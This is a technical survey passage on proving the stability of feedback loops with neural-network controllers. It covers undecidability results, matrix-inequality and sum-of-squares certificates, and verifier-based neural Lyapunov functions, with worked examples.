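A linear plant with a ReLU policy can reproduce any saturated system with matrix D and n states. The policy has two hidden neurons for each component of D x, 2n in total. One adds 1 to the component and the other subtracts 1 before applying the ReLU. The output layer subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's and then subtracts 1, so the network computes π(x) = sat(D x) exactly. For the plant x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), Korda chooses A = 0 and B equal to the identity matrix, so the next state is the network's output and the closed loop is x(t+1) = sat(D x(t)). An algorithm that decided stability for every linear plant with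 a ReLU policy would therefore decide it for every saturated system, which no algorithm can do.

The result also holds for a plant with dynamics of its own (A ≠ 0) if it has one actuator per state. Since A x = ReLU(A x) − ReLU(−A x), the controller can cancel those dynamics with a few more neurons.

Stability is undecidable even in low dimensions. A piecewise affine function is linear plus a constant on each of finitely many regions. The earlier paper *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems* proved that stability is undecidable with two states if the function may jump at the borders between regions. It also proved that stability is decidable with one state for continuous piecewise affine functions, which include every ReLU network. For these continuous functions, the 2001 paper proves that stability is undecidable with three states and leaves the two-state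 case open. ReLU layers can reproduce any continuous piecewise affine function, because such a function is a difference of two maxima of affine functions and max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). Stability is therefore undecidable for ReLU policies on plants with only three states, as long as the number of neurons is unlimited.

### The single-neuron result

A much smaller network can already make the question NP-hard. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, state this for loops with a single neuron and cite two papers, one of them Korda's. The theorem comes from the other, Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997), in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*. It concerns loops of the form

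x(t+1) = A₀ x(t) + u(t) A₁ x(t),  u(t) = v(c · x(t)),

where v is the neuron's activation function and c holds its weights. The neuron's output multiplies the state, so the plant is not linear.

The reduction starts from 3SAT, an NP-hard puzzle with n true-or-false variables and m clauses of three conditions each. A solution sets the variables so that at least one condition in every clause holds. Blondel and Tsitsiklis translate the puzzle into two matrices. If the puzzle has a solution, some sequence of n + 2 multiplications by these matrices stretches some vector by a factor of m. Otherwise, no such sequence stretches any vector by more than a factor of m − 1. They rescale the matrices so that the first case produces growth and the second produces decay. Another n + 2 state variables cycle through a stored pattern of signs, and the neuron selects the next matrix according to the sign at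 the front. The loop is unstable exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The proof applies only to activation functions that level off at both ends, such as a sigmoid or a step, so it does not cover a ReLU. It also does not cover a linear plant to which one neuron adds its output. With a step function, it covers a linear plant whose policy switches between two linear rules according to the sign of one measurement. Blondel and Tsitsiklis add that the proof can be adapted to local stability, so the problem remains hard even for small deviations. They leave open whether stability is decidable for these loops.

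### Linear model predictive control

The previous section's finite-horizon controller, which replans at every step, is a simple case of model predictive control (MPC). MPC controllers are widely used in the process industries and can also keep states and actions within limits. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (Löfberg, September 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide global stability for all such controllers, even with a linear plant, a quadratic cost and linear constraints.

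Such a controller is a continuous piecewise affine function of the state, so specialists had expected the result. It did not follow from the 2001 theorem, because MPC loops are only a subset of piecewise affine loops. Each action must minimise a quadratic cost computed with the plant's own model, and a restriction like that can make an undecidable problem decidable. For example, linear loops are also piecewise affine, but the eigenvalue test decides their stability. Korda's reduction does not cover MPC loops either, because it produces the saturation with a network rather than by solving such a minimisation.

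What was missing was an MPC problem that reproduces any given saturated system. Löfberg takes the plant x(t+1) = 2D x(t) + u(t), a horizon of one step, the cost |x(t)|² + |u(t)|² + |x(t+1)|², and the constraint that every component of x(t+1) lies between −1 and 1. Write z for the next state, so that u = z − 2D x. The part of the cost that depends on z is

|z − 2D x|² + |z|² = 2|z − D x|² + 2|D x|².

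The controller therefore outputs the point of the box nearest to D x, which is sat(D x), so the closed loop is again the saturated system.

The optimisation in this construction has exactly one solution in every state, so neither conflicting constraints nor a long horizon causes the undecidability. Löfberg proves the same result when only the actions are limited, when the controller may exceed the limits for a penalty, and when there are three states and six actions. Replacing a neural policy with a predictive controller does not alone make stability decidable.

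### What engineers can still prove

Undecidability applies to a whole class of loops, but stability may still be easy to prove or disprove for a particular policy. If D is symmetric, for example, the eigenvalue test also determines global stability, because clipping never lengthens a vector. Predictive controllers with suitable constraints and costs on the final predicted state are stable by construction. Detailleur and colleagues prove local stability for a ReLU network trained to imitate a predictive controller. Korda tested a search for sum-of-squares certificates (Lyapunov functions that a computer finds by convex optimisation) on randomly generated linear plants with ReLU policies, some with 50 states and others with 30 network layers. The search certified every stable loop. Random loops need not resemble those that encode a Turing machine, and Korda suggests that average-case analysis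 may suit the problem better than worst-case analysis.

Stability remains undecidable even when the question is limited to a bounded region. Every trajectory of a saturated system enters the box [−1, 1]ⁿ after one step, so deciding stability for starting states in the box is as hard as deciding it for all states. Löfberg draws the same conclusion for MPC. A bounded region still helps with individual proofs, since a verifier can check a proposed Lyapunov function over it.

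Requiring a specific speed of convergence makes the problem finite. Suppose a saturated system with four states must satisfy |x(t)| ≤ 10 · 0.99ᵗ |x(0)|. States in the box have length at most 2, so after 299 steps every state must be shorter than 1 and lie strictly inside the box. A program can therefore stop after computing the set of states reached at step 299. If that set lies strictly inside the box and D passes the eigenvalue test, the loop is stable. Otherwise, it misses the required rate. The computation may still be impractical, because each step can cut each piece of the set into as many as 81 smaller ones.

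Without such a requirement, a method for the whole class must sometimes return no answer or run forever.

### The size of a certificate

A search for a Lyapunov function needs a limit on the function's form, such as the degree of a polynomial. If a formula could compute, from the plant and the weights, a degree high enough for every stable loop, a program could search once at that degree and declare the loop unstable whenever it found nothing. This would decide stability, which no algorithm can do in every case, so Korda concludes that no computable bound exists. The degree needed may grow without limit, or some stable loops may have no Lyapunov function of this type. When a search at degree 4 fails, the policy may therefore be unstable, or the degree may be too low.

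Korda also proves that if the loop has a twice-differentiable Lyapunov function that is at least |x|² and falls by at least |x|² per step, then it has a polynomial Lyapunov function on any bounded region. The theorem does not give the polynomial's degree.

Model uncertainty can make a stability certificate larger even without a neural network. *Lower Bounds on Complexity of Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems* (Ahmadi and Jungers, 2015) studies linear systems whose matrix can switch between two values at any time, as a plant's parameters might. It shows that for every positive integer d, there are systems of the same fixed dimension that are stable under all such switching but have no polynomial Lyapunov function of degree d or less. These systems also have no Lyapunov function made of d or fewer quadratic pieces, and none whose level sets have d or fewer flat faces.

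### Disturbances

The undecidability theorems assume an exact model and no disturbance, but input-to-state stability (ISS) is undecidable too. Blondel and colleagues show that their problem stays undecidable when some power of D is zero. A system of this kind is stable only if a fixed number of steps, k, takes every starting state exactly to zero. Now add a disturbance:

x(t+1) = sat(D x(t)) + d(t).

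One step multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, the norm of D. Without the disturbance, the state would be zero after k steps, so the disturbance can move it at most (1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) sup|d| from zero. The loop is input-to-state stable (ISS) exactly when it is stable without the disturbance. Since that stability is undecidable, no algorithm can decide ISS in every case.

The gain in this bound can be enormous, since k can exceed any computable function of the dimension. Engineers usually want a more specific guarantee, such as that wind up to a given strength moves the pendulum by no more than two degrees. The proofs do not settle whether an algorithm can decide if such a guarantee holds. They encode a machine's tape in ever finer digits of the state, and a disturbance of fixed size can overwrite all but the first few digits.

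## Proofs by matrix inequalities and polynomials

No algorithm can decide stability for every neural policy, so practical methods look for proofs that succeed for many policies but sometimes fail. One large family of methods describes the network, and any part of the plant that the model may get wrong, only by inequalities that the real components satisfy. These methods then try to prove stability for every policy and plant that satisfy the inequalities, which covers the real ones if they do. However, the inequalities also allow policies and plants that don't exist, and if any allowed combination is unstable, the proof is impossible even if the real loop is stable.

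### Small gains and sectors

The plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) has a gain of 2 from u to x, because a constant input u makes the state settle at 2u and the plant amplifies no other input more. By the small-gain theorem, a loop is stable if the product of the gains around it is less than 1, since a deviation then shrinks with each trip around the loop. The loop is therefore stable with any policy whose gain is below 0.5. For a linear policy u = kx, this means a slope k between −0.5 and 0.5.

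Substituting the policy into the plant gives x(t+1) = (0.5 + k)x(t), which is stable for every k between −1.5 and 0.5. The theorem fails to certify half of these slopes, including k = −0.5, which brings the state to zero in one step. Control engineers call such a test conservative, meaning that it rejects some stable loops. The theorem is conservative here because a gain measures only the size of an action, not whether it pushes the state towards zero or away from it.

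A sector bound also records the direction. A policy lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph lies between the lines αx and βx, or

(π(x) − αx)(βx − π(x)) ≥ 0.

Take α = −1.4, β = 0.4 and V(x) = x². For the plant above, multiplying out gives

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) + (u + 1.4x)(0.4x − u) = −0.19x²

for all x and u. The product on the left is nonnegative for every policy in the sector, so V falls by at least 0.19x² per step. The loop is therefore stable even if the policy is nonlinear or changes over time. The same calculation works for any sector strictly inside [−1.5, 0.5], so the sector bound recovers the whole range. With more states and many neurons, some conservatism usually returns.

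### The matrix condition

The sector inequality is a quadratic constraint, a quadratic inequality that links a component's inputs and outputs. The proof generalises to any number of them. Let V(x) = xᵀPx, and let s₁, …, sₙ be quadratic expressions that the constraints make nonnegative. The task is to find a positive definite matrix P and nonnegative multipliers λ₁, …, λₙ such that

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) + λ₁s₁ + … + λₙsₙ < 0

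for all nonzero values of the signals. For a linear plant, the left side is a quadratic form in the signals, so the condition says that a certain symmetric matrix is negative definite. For the scalar example with V = px² and one multiplier λ, the matrix is

| | x | u |
|---|---|---|
| x | −0.75p + 0.56λ | (p − λ)/2 |
| u | (p − λ)/2 | p − λ |

Setting p = λ = 1 reproduces the identity above, and a slightly larger λ makes the matrix strictly negative definite. The matrix entries depend linearly on the unknowns p and λ, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). LMIs are convex, so standard semidefinite programming software can find a solution efficiently if one exists.

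Some components satisfy no useful inequality at each instant but satisfy one over time. A motor with internal dynamics can store energy and release it later, so its output q may briefly exceed γ times its input p while the running total of γ²p² − q² stays nonnegative. This condition on the running total is an integral quadratic constraint (IQC). It bounds the motor's gain, and the small-gain theorem, which uses only such bounds, is a special case of the matrix condition. An IQC can also apply to filtered signals, which lets the permitted error depend on frequency. This suits a model that is accurate for slow motions but poor for fast vibrations.

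### Early uses in reinforcement learning

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control with Static and Dynamic Stability* (2001), Kretchmar, Young, Anderson and colleagues at Colorado State University brought these tools to reinforcement learning. They treated the neurons of a small policy network as sector-bounded components and the changing weights as an uncertainty. They computed how far the weights could move with the loop still provably stable, let the learner adjust them within those limits, and repeated the two steps. The guarantee therefore applied during learning as well as afterwards.

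The group used both IQCs and μ analysis, the standard robustness test for linear loops with several separate uncertainties. With two uncertain factors, δ₁ and δ₂, the uncertainties form a diagonal matrix Δ, and a matrix M describes how the rest of the loop connects them at a given frequency. The loop reaches the edge of instability when det(I − MΔ) = 0, and μ is 1 divided by the size of the smallest Δ for which this happens. For example, if M has zeros on its diagonal and 4 and 0.04 off it, the determinant is 1 − 0.16δ₁δ₂. The smallest Δ that makes this zero has both factors at 2.5, so μ = 0.4. The small-gain theorem doesn't account for the uncertainties being separate. It depends only on M's largest amplification, which is 4, so it permits uncertainties only up to 0.25, a tenth of the true limit. Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, so software computes upper and lower bounds. For a neural policy,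 an engineer can linearise the network around the equilibrium, but the result gives no region of attraction. The alternative is to treat each neuron as another uncertainty.

Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, bounded the policy's gradients instead of its weights. Their plant is

dx/dt = A x + B u + g(x),

where g may be nonlinear and uncertain. A semidefinite program checks whether the loop has finite gain for every policy whose partial derivatives stay between given limits. In the discrete-time example above, −1.4 and 0.4 would be such limits for a policy with π(0) = 0. The policy may change over time, so the learner can keep updating its weights while the loop runs. If the network becomes too steep, the algorithm scales down the weights of every layer until it is back within a certified bound. The authors tested the method on flight formation and on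 frequency control in a power grid, and report high performance within the certified limits.

The method requires the linear part A to be stable without the policy. This excludes the upright pendulum unless another controller already balances it. The analysis treats the learner's random exploratory actions as a disturbance with bounded energy, so it does not cover a persistent force.

### From activation functions to a region of attraction

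*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) allows plants that are unstable on their own. It separates the network into a linear part and its activation functions. If v contains the inputs of all the activation functions and w their outputs, then, apart from constants, the action is a linear function of w, and v is a linear function of x and w. The only nonlinear relations left are wᵢ = tanh(vᵢ), one for each neuron.

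For inputs of any size, tanh lies in the sector [0, 1]. This bound alone is too loose to prove that the controller stabilizes the pendulum. Such a proof would have to hold for every function in the sector, including the one that is always zero. A network with that activation function applies no torque, so the rod falls.

A bound on the inputs removes the problem. For inputs v between −c and c, tanh(v) lies between the lines αv and v, where α = tanh(c)/c. The lower slope α is 0.997 for c = 0.1, 0.90 for c = 0.6 and 0.63 for c = 1.4. A neuron with small inputs behaves almost like a linear gain, so the proof has to cover a smaller set of functions.

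Yin and colleagues choose limits for the first layer's inputs. Interval arithmetic turns these into limits for that layer's outputs, then for the second layer's inputs, and so on through the network. The limits give each neuron its own sector. If the LMI of the previous subsection then has a solution, it yields a candidate V(x) = xᵀPx.

The argument is still circular at this point, because the sectors hold only while the state keeps the neurons' inputs within their limits. A second LMI closes the gap. For each row W of the first layer's weight matrix, with limit c, it requires

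W P⁻¹ Wᵀ ≤ c²,

which means that the ellipsoid {V ≤ 1} contains no state that violates the limit. Inside the ellipsoid the sectors therefore hold and V falls. By the usual Lyapunov argument, the whole ellipsoid belongs to the region of attraction, and the solver looks for a large one by minimising the trace of P.

A small limit c gives tight sectors but confines the ellipsoid to a small part of the state space, while a large one makes the sectors so loose that the LMI has no solution. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of values and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid. Comparisons with verifiers (programs that prove an inequality for every point of a region) have measured how conservative these approximations are for trained policies.

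A local certificate of this kind also covers only limited disturbances. Suppose that the policy in the scalar example lies in the sector [−1.4, 0.4] only for |x| ≤ r. With a disturbance d added to the plant, the next state has magnitude at most 0.9|x| + |d|, so the state is certain to stay within r only if |d| ≤ 0.1r. A larger disturbance can move the state outside this range, where the sector bound fails and the proof no longer applies. A similar limit can be computed for an ellipsoid, but Yin and colleagues do not include disturbances in their theorems.

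### Omitted dynamics in the pendulum and the vehicle

To represent model uncertainty such as delay or omitted dynamics, Yin and colleagues connect the plant to an uncertain block Δ, like the one in Wang and colleagues' loop, and describe the block by an IQC. The block can also represent a nonlinear term of the plant, and any internal state must start at zero. Because the IQC constrains only running totals, V need not fall at every step. Summing the inequality over time shows that V, extended to include the state of the IQC's filter, never exceeds its starting value and that the plant's state converges to zero.

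The same inequality can link a neuron's behaviour at successive times. The slope of tanh stays between 0 and 1, which limits how much a neuron's output can change from one step to the next. An "off-by-one" IQC expresses this limit, but it adds one state per neuron to the analysis, so the computation takes longer.

The first example is a pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a motor limited to 0.7 Nm. A policy-gradient method, which adjusts the network's weights directly to raise the expected return, trained a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. Gravity's torque is m g l (θ − q), where q = θ − sin θ is treated as the output of the block Δ. For angles up to 0.73 radians, or 42 degrees, q lies between 0 and 0.087θ. The motor limit is represented by another sector bound. With these two bounds, the LMIs have a solution, and the resulting ellipse of angles and velocities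 lies within the 42-degree limit.

This certificate does not cover errors in the mass or length, or outside forces. The uncertain block represents a term that the engineer knows exactly. The pendulum is also easy to balance because its friction is high. With the motor off, a small deviation from upright takes about half a second to double, and the policy acts every 0.02 seconds.

The second example does include model error. The plant is a car travelling at 28 m/s, with four states that describe its sideways position and heading relative to the lane. The policy again has two layers of 32 neurons, and it sets the steering angle. An unknown linear system with a gain of at most 0.1 sits between the policy and the car, so the steering actuator may distort its command by up to 10% at any frequency.

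| Constraints on the neurons | Trace of P (smaller is better) | det(P⁻¹) | Largest c with a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local sectors | 4.4 | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 0.67 |
| Local sectors and off-by-one IQC | 2.9 | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 1.4 |

The first two columns of results are for c = 0.6. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of det(P⁻¹), so the additional constraint makes the certified region about 1.9 times as large for the same policy and plant. The region is smaller without the constraint because the neurons are described loosely.

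During training, the road's curvature varied at random between −1/200 and 1/200 per metre, but the analysis sets it to zero. The proof therefore shows that a car with an imperfect actuator returns to its lane on a straight road. It does not bound how far the car drifts in a bend, where the curvature acts as a persistent disturbance.

### Training with a guaranteed margin

If the LMIs have no solution for a trained policy, the engineer can change the policy. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, build the robustness requirement into training. They express it as a disk margin. For a linear loop, imagine multiplying the actuator's signal at each frequency by a complex number

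f = (1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), with |δ| < α.

The magnitude of f changes the actuator's strength, and its angle shifts the phase, so a sinusoidal signal arrives early or late. Traditional margins vary one of these at a time, and a loop with a large margin for each can still fail under an arbitrarily small change in both. The disk covers simultaneous changes in both. For α = 0.353, the actuator may be up to 30% weaker or 43% stronger than the model assumes if the phase is right, or up to 20 degrees out of phase if the strength is right. To handle neural policies, the paper replaces δ with any block, linear or not, whose gain is below α, and derives an LMI that proves stability for all such blocks.

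Each reinforcement-learning step raises the reward but may destroy the stability margin. After each step, if an LMI cannot certify the new weights, a projection moves them to nearby values that it can certify. Searching for the weights and the Lyapunov function together is nonconvex because the constraints contain their product. A change of variables makes the projection convex when the multiplier for the actuator uncertainty is held fixed.

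The test plant is a flexible rod on a cart. The policy has two memory states and 16 tanh neurons, and the reward cannot exceed 4,000. Two neural policies without a margin reached about 3,000, averaged over three training runs. The neural policy with the guaranteed margin reached about 2,250, a quarter less. A linear policy with the same guarantee reached 1,500, about half the reward of the neural policies without a margin.

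The training simulator has four states and includes the bending of the rod. The certificate uses a rigid two-state model and omits the 20 N force limit. The guarantee extends to the flexible rod only if bending changes the plant by no more than the disk allows. Junnarkar and colleagues present the rigid model as a demonstration of designing with a simpler model and do not prove that the flexible rod meets this condition.

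### Polynomial certificates

LMIs with a quadratic V always give ellipsoids, and they need a bound in place of every nonlinear term. Sum-of-squares methods let V and the multipliers be polynomials of higher degree. Checking that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but it is obvious if the polynomial is a sum of squares, as in

x⁴ − 2x²y + 2y² = (x² − y)² + y².

A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals zᵀQz, where z is a vector of products of the variables and Q is positive semidefinite. The search for a Lyapunov function V is therefore again a semidefinite program. Polynomials can also describe a ReLU neuron exactly. Its output y for input v is the only number that satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y(y − v) = 0.

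Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, apply the method to plants in continuous time. For a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring whose stiffness grows with displacement, they prove global stability under a ReLU policy with two layers of two neurons. When they replace the cubic spring force with a sector bound, they can prove stability only within a circle of radius 0.2. The oscillator is stable without control, so it did not need the policy for stability. Their second plant has three states, and its dynamics include a product of two of them. It is unstable without its policy, a tanh network with five layers of five neurons. Using a quadratic V, they certify a region close to the true one, which they found by exhaustive search.

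In their pendulum example, the length is nominally 0.5 m but may be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 m. The inequality (5 − 1/l)(1/l − 1.25) ≥ 0 expresses this range as one more polynomial constraint. With a tanh network of the same size as before, they prove stability for every length in the range with a single search. The analysis covers only angles within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) and velocities within 0.3 radians per second. For a fixed length, they find a certificate in a box three times as wide in angle and nearly five times as wide in velocity.

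Large networks make the method hard to compute because the matrix Q has one row for each product in z. A full polynomial of degree four in 2 states and 64 neurons, the size of Yin and colleagues' pendulum loop, requires 2,278 rows, while their own LMI has fewer than 70. Sum-of-squares examples therefore tend to use small networks or leave out most of the possible terms.

Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, address several weaknesses. One is that tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, so earlier work could only enclose it between bounds. They propose a similar S-shaped function,

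y = cv/√(1 + c²v²),

which a polynomial equation and one inequality describe exactly. An engineer who trains a network with this function avoids the approximation altogether.

Another weakness is that a search for a local proof can accept a function V that does not prove stability, if it requires only that V be nonnegative and decreasing on a bounded region. For example, the plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) is unstable, yet V = (x² − 4)²/5 is nonnegative and falls by at least x² at every step taken from |x| ≤ ½. V falls because it has a peak at the origin and the state moves away from it. Earlier procedures therefore needed a second optimisation to find a level set of V inside the region, and sometimes there was none. Detailleur and colleagues search for V together with a set that trajectories cannot leave. They start with a small set from the linearised loop and enlarge it in rounds, each of which gives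 a valid proof.

They test this on a plant with two states,

x₁(t+1) = x₁ + 0.1x₂,  x₂(t+1) = 1.05x₂ + 0.1 sat(u).

Once |x₂| reaches 2, no action can bring it back, so stability can only be proved locally. The policy is the ReLU network from the previous section that imitates a predictive controller. It has two layers of five neurons and was trained on 62,500 samples. After seven rounds, the certified region was smaller than the set of states from which the predictive controller can operate, but it included some states outside that set. The predictive controller was designed to tolerate errors of up to 0.1 in the action, whereas the network's certificate assumes an exact plant model and no disturbance.

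### Positive systems and implicit networks

A plant's structure can greatly reduce the computation a proof needs. In a positive system, such as a set of chemical concentrations, states that start nonnegative stay nonnegative as long as the inputs are nonnegative. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami, 2025) considers linear plants dx/dt = Ax + Bu with measurement y = Cx, where B and C have no negative entries. If the network's output lies between Σ₁y and Σ₂y, the proof requires only that A + BΣ₁C have no negative entries off its diagonal and that A + BΣ₂C be stable. For general plants, stability at the ends of a sector does not guarantee stability for the nonlinear policies between them.

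Their example has two states, is unstable without control, and uses a network trained to imitate a standard industrial controller. The measurement is y = x₁ + x₂. The network stays in the safe sector, from −3 to −1.276, for y up to 12.2, and a short calculation shows that every trajectory starting with nonnegative states and y ≤ 5.12 keeps y below 12.2. Bounding the network and checking the matrices takes 0.0005 seconds, compared with 1.03 seconds for the method of Yin and colleagues, which certifies a smaller region.

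Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues also report a larger region, an ellipse computed in 5.45 seconds from a quadratic Lyapunov function V. The evidence for this region is weaker because the algorithm checks only sampled points on the boundary to confirm that V falls. The ellipse also reaches x₁ = 16 on one axis, where y exceeds 12.2 and the sector bound no longer supports the claim.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, extend the LMI approach to networks with internal loops. Their policy computes a hidden vector η from the measurement y by solving an equation, and then the action:

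η = φ(Wη + Uy),  u = Ky + Vη.

The equation must have exactly one solution for every y. With a single ReLU and W = 2, the equation η = ReLU(2η − 1) has two solutions, 0 and 1, and η = ReLU(2η + 1) has none. A unique solution exists if the largest eigenvalue of |W|, the matrix of absolute values, is below 1. An ordinary layered network always meets this condition, because its layers feed only forwards, which makes the eigenvalue zero.

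A further LMI then proves global exponential stability for a linear plant with an exact model. The direct term Ky makes global proofs possible even for some unstable plants. The global sector [0, 1] includes the case where every neuron outputs zero, but the action Ky remains in that case and may stabilise the plant. Training is still a heuristic search, and Calafiore and El Ghaoui accept a policy only after it passes a separate check. They also bound the discounted cost, but the stability LMI is still necessary because a finite discounted cost does not imply stability, as the doubling plant showed.

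The table compares worked examples from this section. None of their certificates includes a persistent outside force.

| Example | States in the certificate | Network | Model error covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, pendulum | 2 | 64 tanh neurons | None |
| Yin and colleagues, car | 4 | 64 tanh neurons | Actuator distortion up to 10% |
| Junnarkar and colleagues, rod on a cart | 2 | 16 tanh neurons with memory | Actuator 30% weaker to 43% stronger, or 20 degrees of phase |
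| Newton and Papachristodoulou, pendulum | 2 | 25 tanh neurons | Length from 0.2 to 0.8 m |
| Detailleur and colleagues, imitated controller | 2 | 10 ReLU neurons, plus 2 for the action limit | None |

### Delay

None of these examples includes delay either, and guarantees for learned policies under delay remain largely unresolved. Delay narrows the range of stable slopes even for the scalar plant. Without delay, the policy u = kx stabilizes the plant for k between −1.5 and 0.5. If the policy receives the state one step late, the loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + kx(t−1), and k must lie between −1 and 0.5. The lower limit rises to −0.78 with a delay of two steps and −0.68 with three, and it approaches −0.5 as the delay grows.

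The remaining range, −0.5 to 0.5, is the one the small-gain theorem gave at the start. A delay moves a signal in time without amplifying it, so its gain is 1 and the product of the gains doesn't change. The theorem therefore proves stability for every fixed delay at once. The range is conservative for the undelayed loop but exact when the delay is fixed and completely unknown. The theorem gives no such guarantee for a plant that is unstable on its own, such as the pendulum, because the plant's gain is infinite.

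When the delay is known and constant, one can add a digital controller's past measurements to the state and apply the earlier methods to the larger system. For an uncertain delay, one can use the theorem of Yin and colleagues by writing the delayed action as u(t) + q(t), where q is the error that the delay causes. This error is small for slow signals but can reach twice the size of u for fast ones. An IQC with a filter can express this dependence on frequency.

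The disk margin allows a phase error of 20 degrees, but any fixed delay exceeds that at high enough frequencies, because its phase error grows with frequency. A delay of 0.01 seconds shifts a signal of 5.6 cycles per second by 20 degrees and faster signals by more. In a linear loop this need not matter, because the loop often hardly responds to fast signals, and an engineer can check that frequency by frequency. The certificate of Junnarkar and colleagues for neural policies requires the error to stay inside the disk at all frequencies, so it does not cover even a very short pure delay.

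## Computer-verified Lyapunov functions without disturbances

A verifier works with the trained network itself, whereas matrix inequalities use only bounds on it. Given the plant's equations, the policy's weights and a candidate Lyapunov function V, the verifier tries to prove that V falls at every state in a bounded region. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a loop is stable. Checking a given V over a given region is easier, but it can still be slow. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) proves that this check is co-NP-complete when V is a ReLU network. A computer can confirm a counterexample quickly, but probably no fast method can always confirm that none exists.

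### Training on counterexamples

V can itself be a neural network. Training starts from states sampled in the region, with a loss function that penalises violations of the Lyapunov conditions. For a plant in continuous time, Yarbrough and colleagues minimise

V(0)² + average of s(−V(x)) + 1.5 × average of s(∇V(x) · f(x, π(x))),

where s is a smooth version of the ReLU. The first term pushes V towards zero at the equilibrium. The others are large where V is negative or rises along the trajectory.

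A good fit at the samples does not guarantee that V meets the conditions at the states between them. A second program, the verifier, therefore searches the region for counterexamples, which are states where V is not positive or does not fall. Training then resumes with these states added to the training set. The cycle repeats until the verifier proves that no counterexamples remain. This procedure is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS).

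The policy can be held fixed or trained jointly with V. Many published proofs are for jointly trained policies, which were trained to make the proof succeed instead of to earn a high reward.

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses network architectures that make V positive whatever the weights, which leaves fewer conditions to verify. It checks the remaining conditions by mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method that can represent each ReLU's on or off state with a yes-or-no variable. It can then enlarge the certified region without retraining.

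### How a verifier proves an inequality

The most widely used verifier in recent work is α,β-CROWN. Its developers describe it in a tutorial, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. Write g(x) = f(x, π(x)) for the next state of a discrete-time loop. The verifier has to show that every x in a box B satisfies

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B, or else V(x) ≥ ρ.

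Here κ, between 0 and 1, is the required rate of decrease. The condition exempts points where V(x) ≥ ρ because the verifier accepts only boxes, while the set {V < ρ} usually has a curved boundary. If the condition holds and V is positive away from the equilibrium, the part of the box where V < ρ belongs to the region of attraction, by the usual Lyapunov argument.

The software breaks the whole expression, including plant, policy and V, into elementary operations. It encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions. For a ReLU whose input z ranges from a negative number a to a positive number b, the enclosure is

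αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Working backwards from the output to x, the software combines these enclosures into a single linear bound on the expression. A linear function takes its extreme values at corners of the box, so the final check is easy.

The doubling plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) shows why the bounds can be loose. Let a small ReLU network compute the policy

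u = 1.5 ReLU(−x) − 1.5 ReLU(x),

which is just −1.5x, so the next state is 0.5x. For x between −1 and 1, the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A method that only passes ranges forward finds that 2x lies in [−2, 2] and u in [−1.5, 1.5], and concludes that the next state lies in [−3.5, 3.5]. It has lost the fact that both terms depend on the same x. Linear bounds with α = ½ retain this dependence and give 0.5x ± 0.75, or a range of [−1.25, 1.25]. That is still too loose to show that the state stays in the box. Splitting the box at zero solves the problem, because each neuron is then entirely on or entirely off in each half and the bounds are exact.

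This repeated splitting is called branch and bound. The verifier sets aside every box in which it has proved the condition and splits the rest, either along the longest edge or along the edge where the linear bound varies most. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Before any splitting, α,β-CROWN searches for counterexamples by following gradients from many starting points, since a single counterexample makes further work pointless. If time runs out before it finds a proof or a counterexample, the result is "unknown".

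Splitting does not help at the equilibrium, where V and its change are both zero. Close to it, V decreases by less than the numerical error, so verifiers usually exclude a small neighbourhood. Yarbrough and colleagues report excluded radii of about 0.01 and 0.0001 for two older tools, and use 0.000001 in their own. A separate argument can sometimes cover the excluded neighbourhood. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* does so for a magnetically levitated iron ball using the eigenvalues of the linearised loop, whose real parts are all below −7.4.

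### From dReal to bound propagation

The proof for the iron ball, which has three states, used dReal, an older solver for formulas with nonlinear functions of real numbers. dReal either proves that no counterexample exists or reports that one exists up to a chosen tolerance. Such a report can be a false alarm, which is one reason tools based on dReal need a larger gap around the equilibrium. General-purpose solvers of this type also make little use of graphics processors.

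Chang, Roohi and Gao popularised the joint training of a policy and a neural Lyapunov function in 2019, according to *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026). They used a solver to generate counterexamples. In 2021, Dai and co-authors applied mixed-integer programming to the problem. Wu and co-authors (2023) required the Lyapunov function V to decrease only within the region of attraction, which made larger certified regions possible. Yang and co-authors (2024) found counterexamples with a gradient search that takes little compute and used α,β-CROWN for the final proof.

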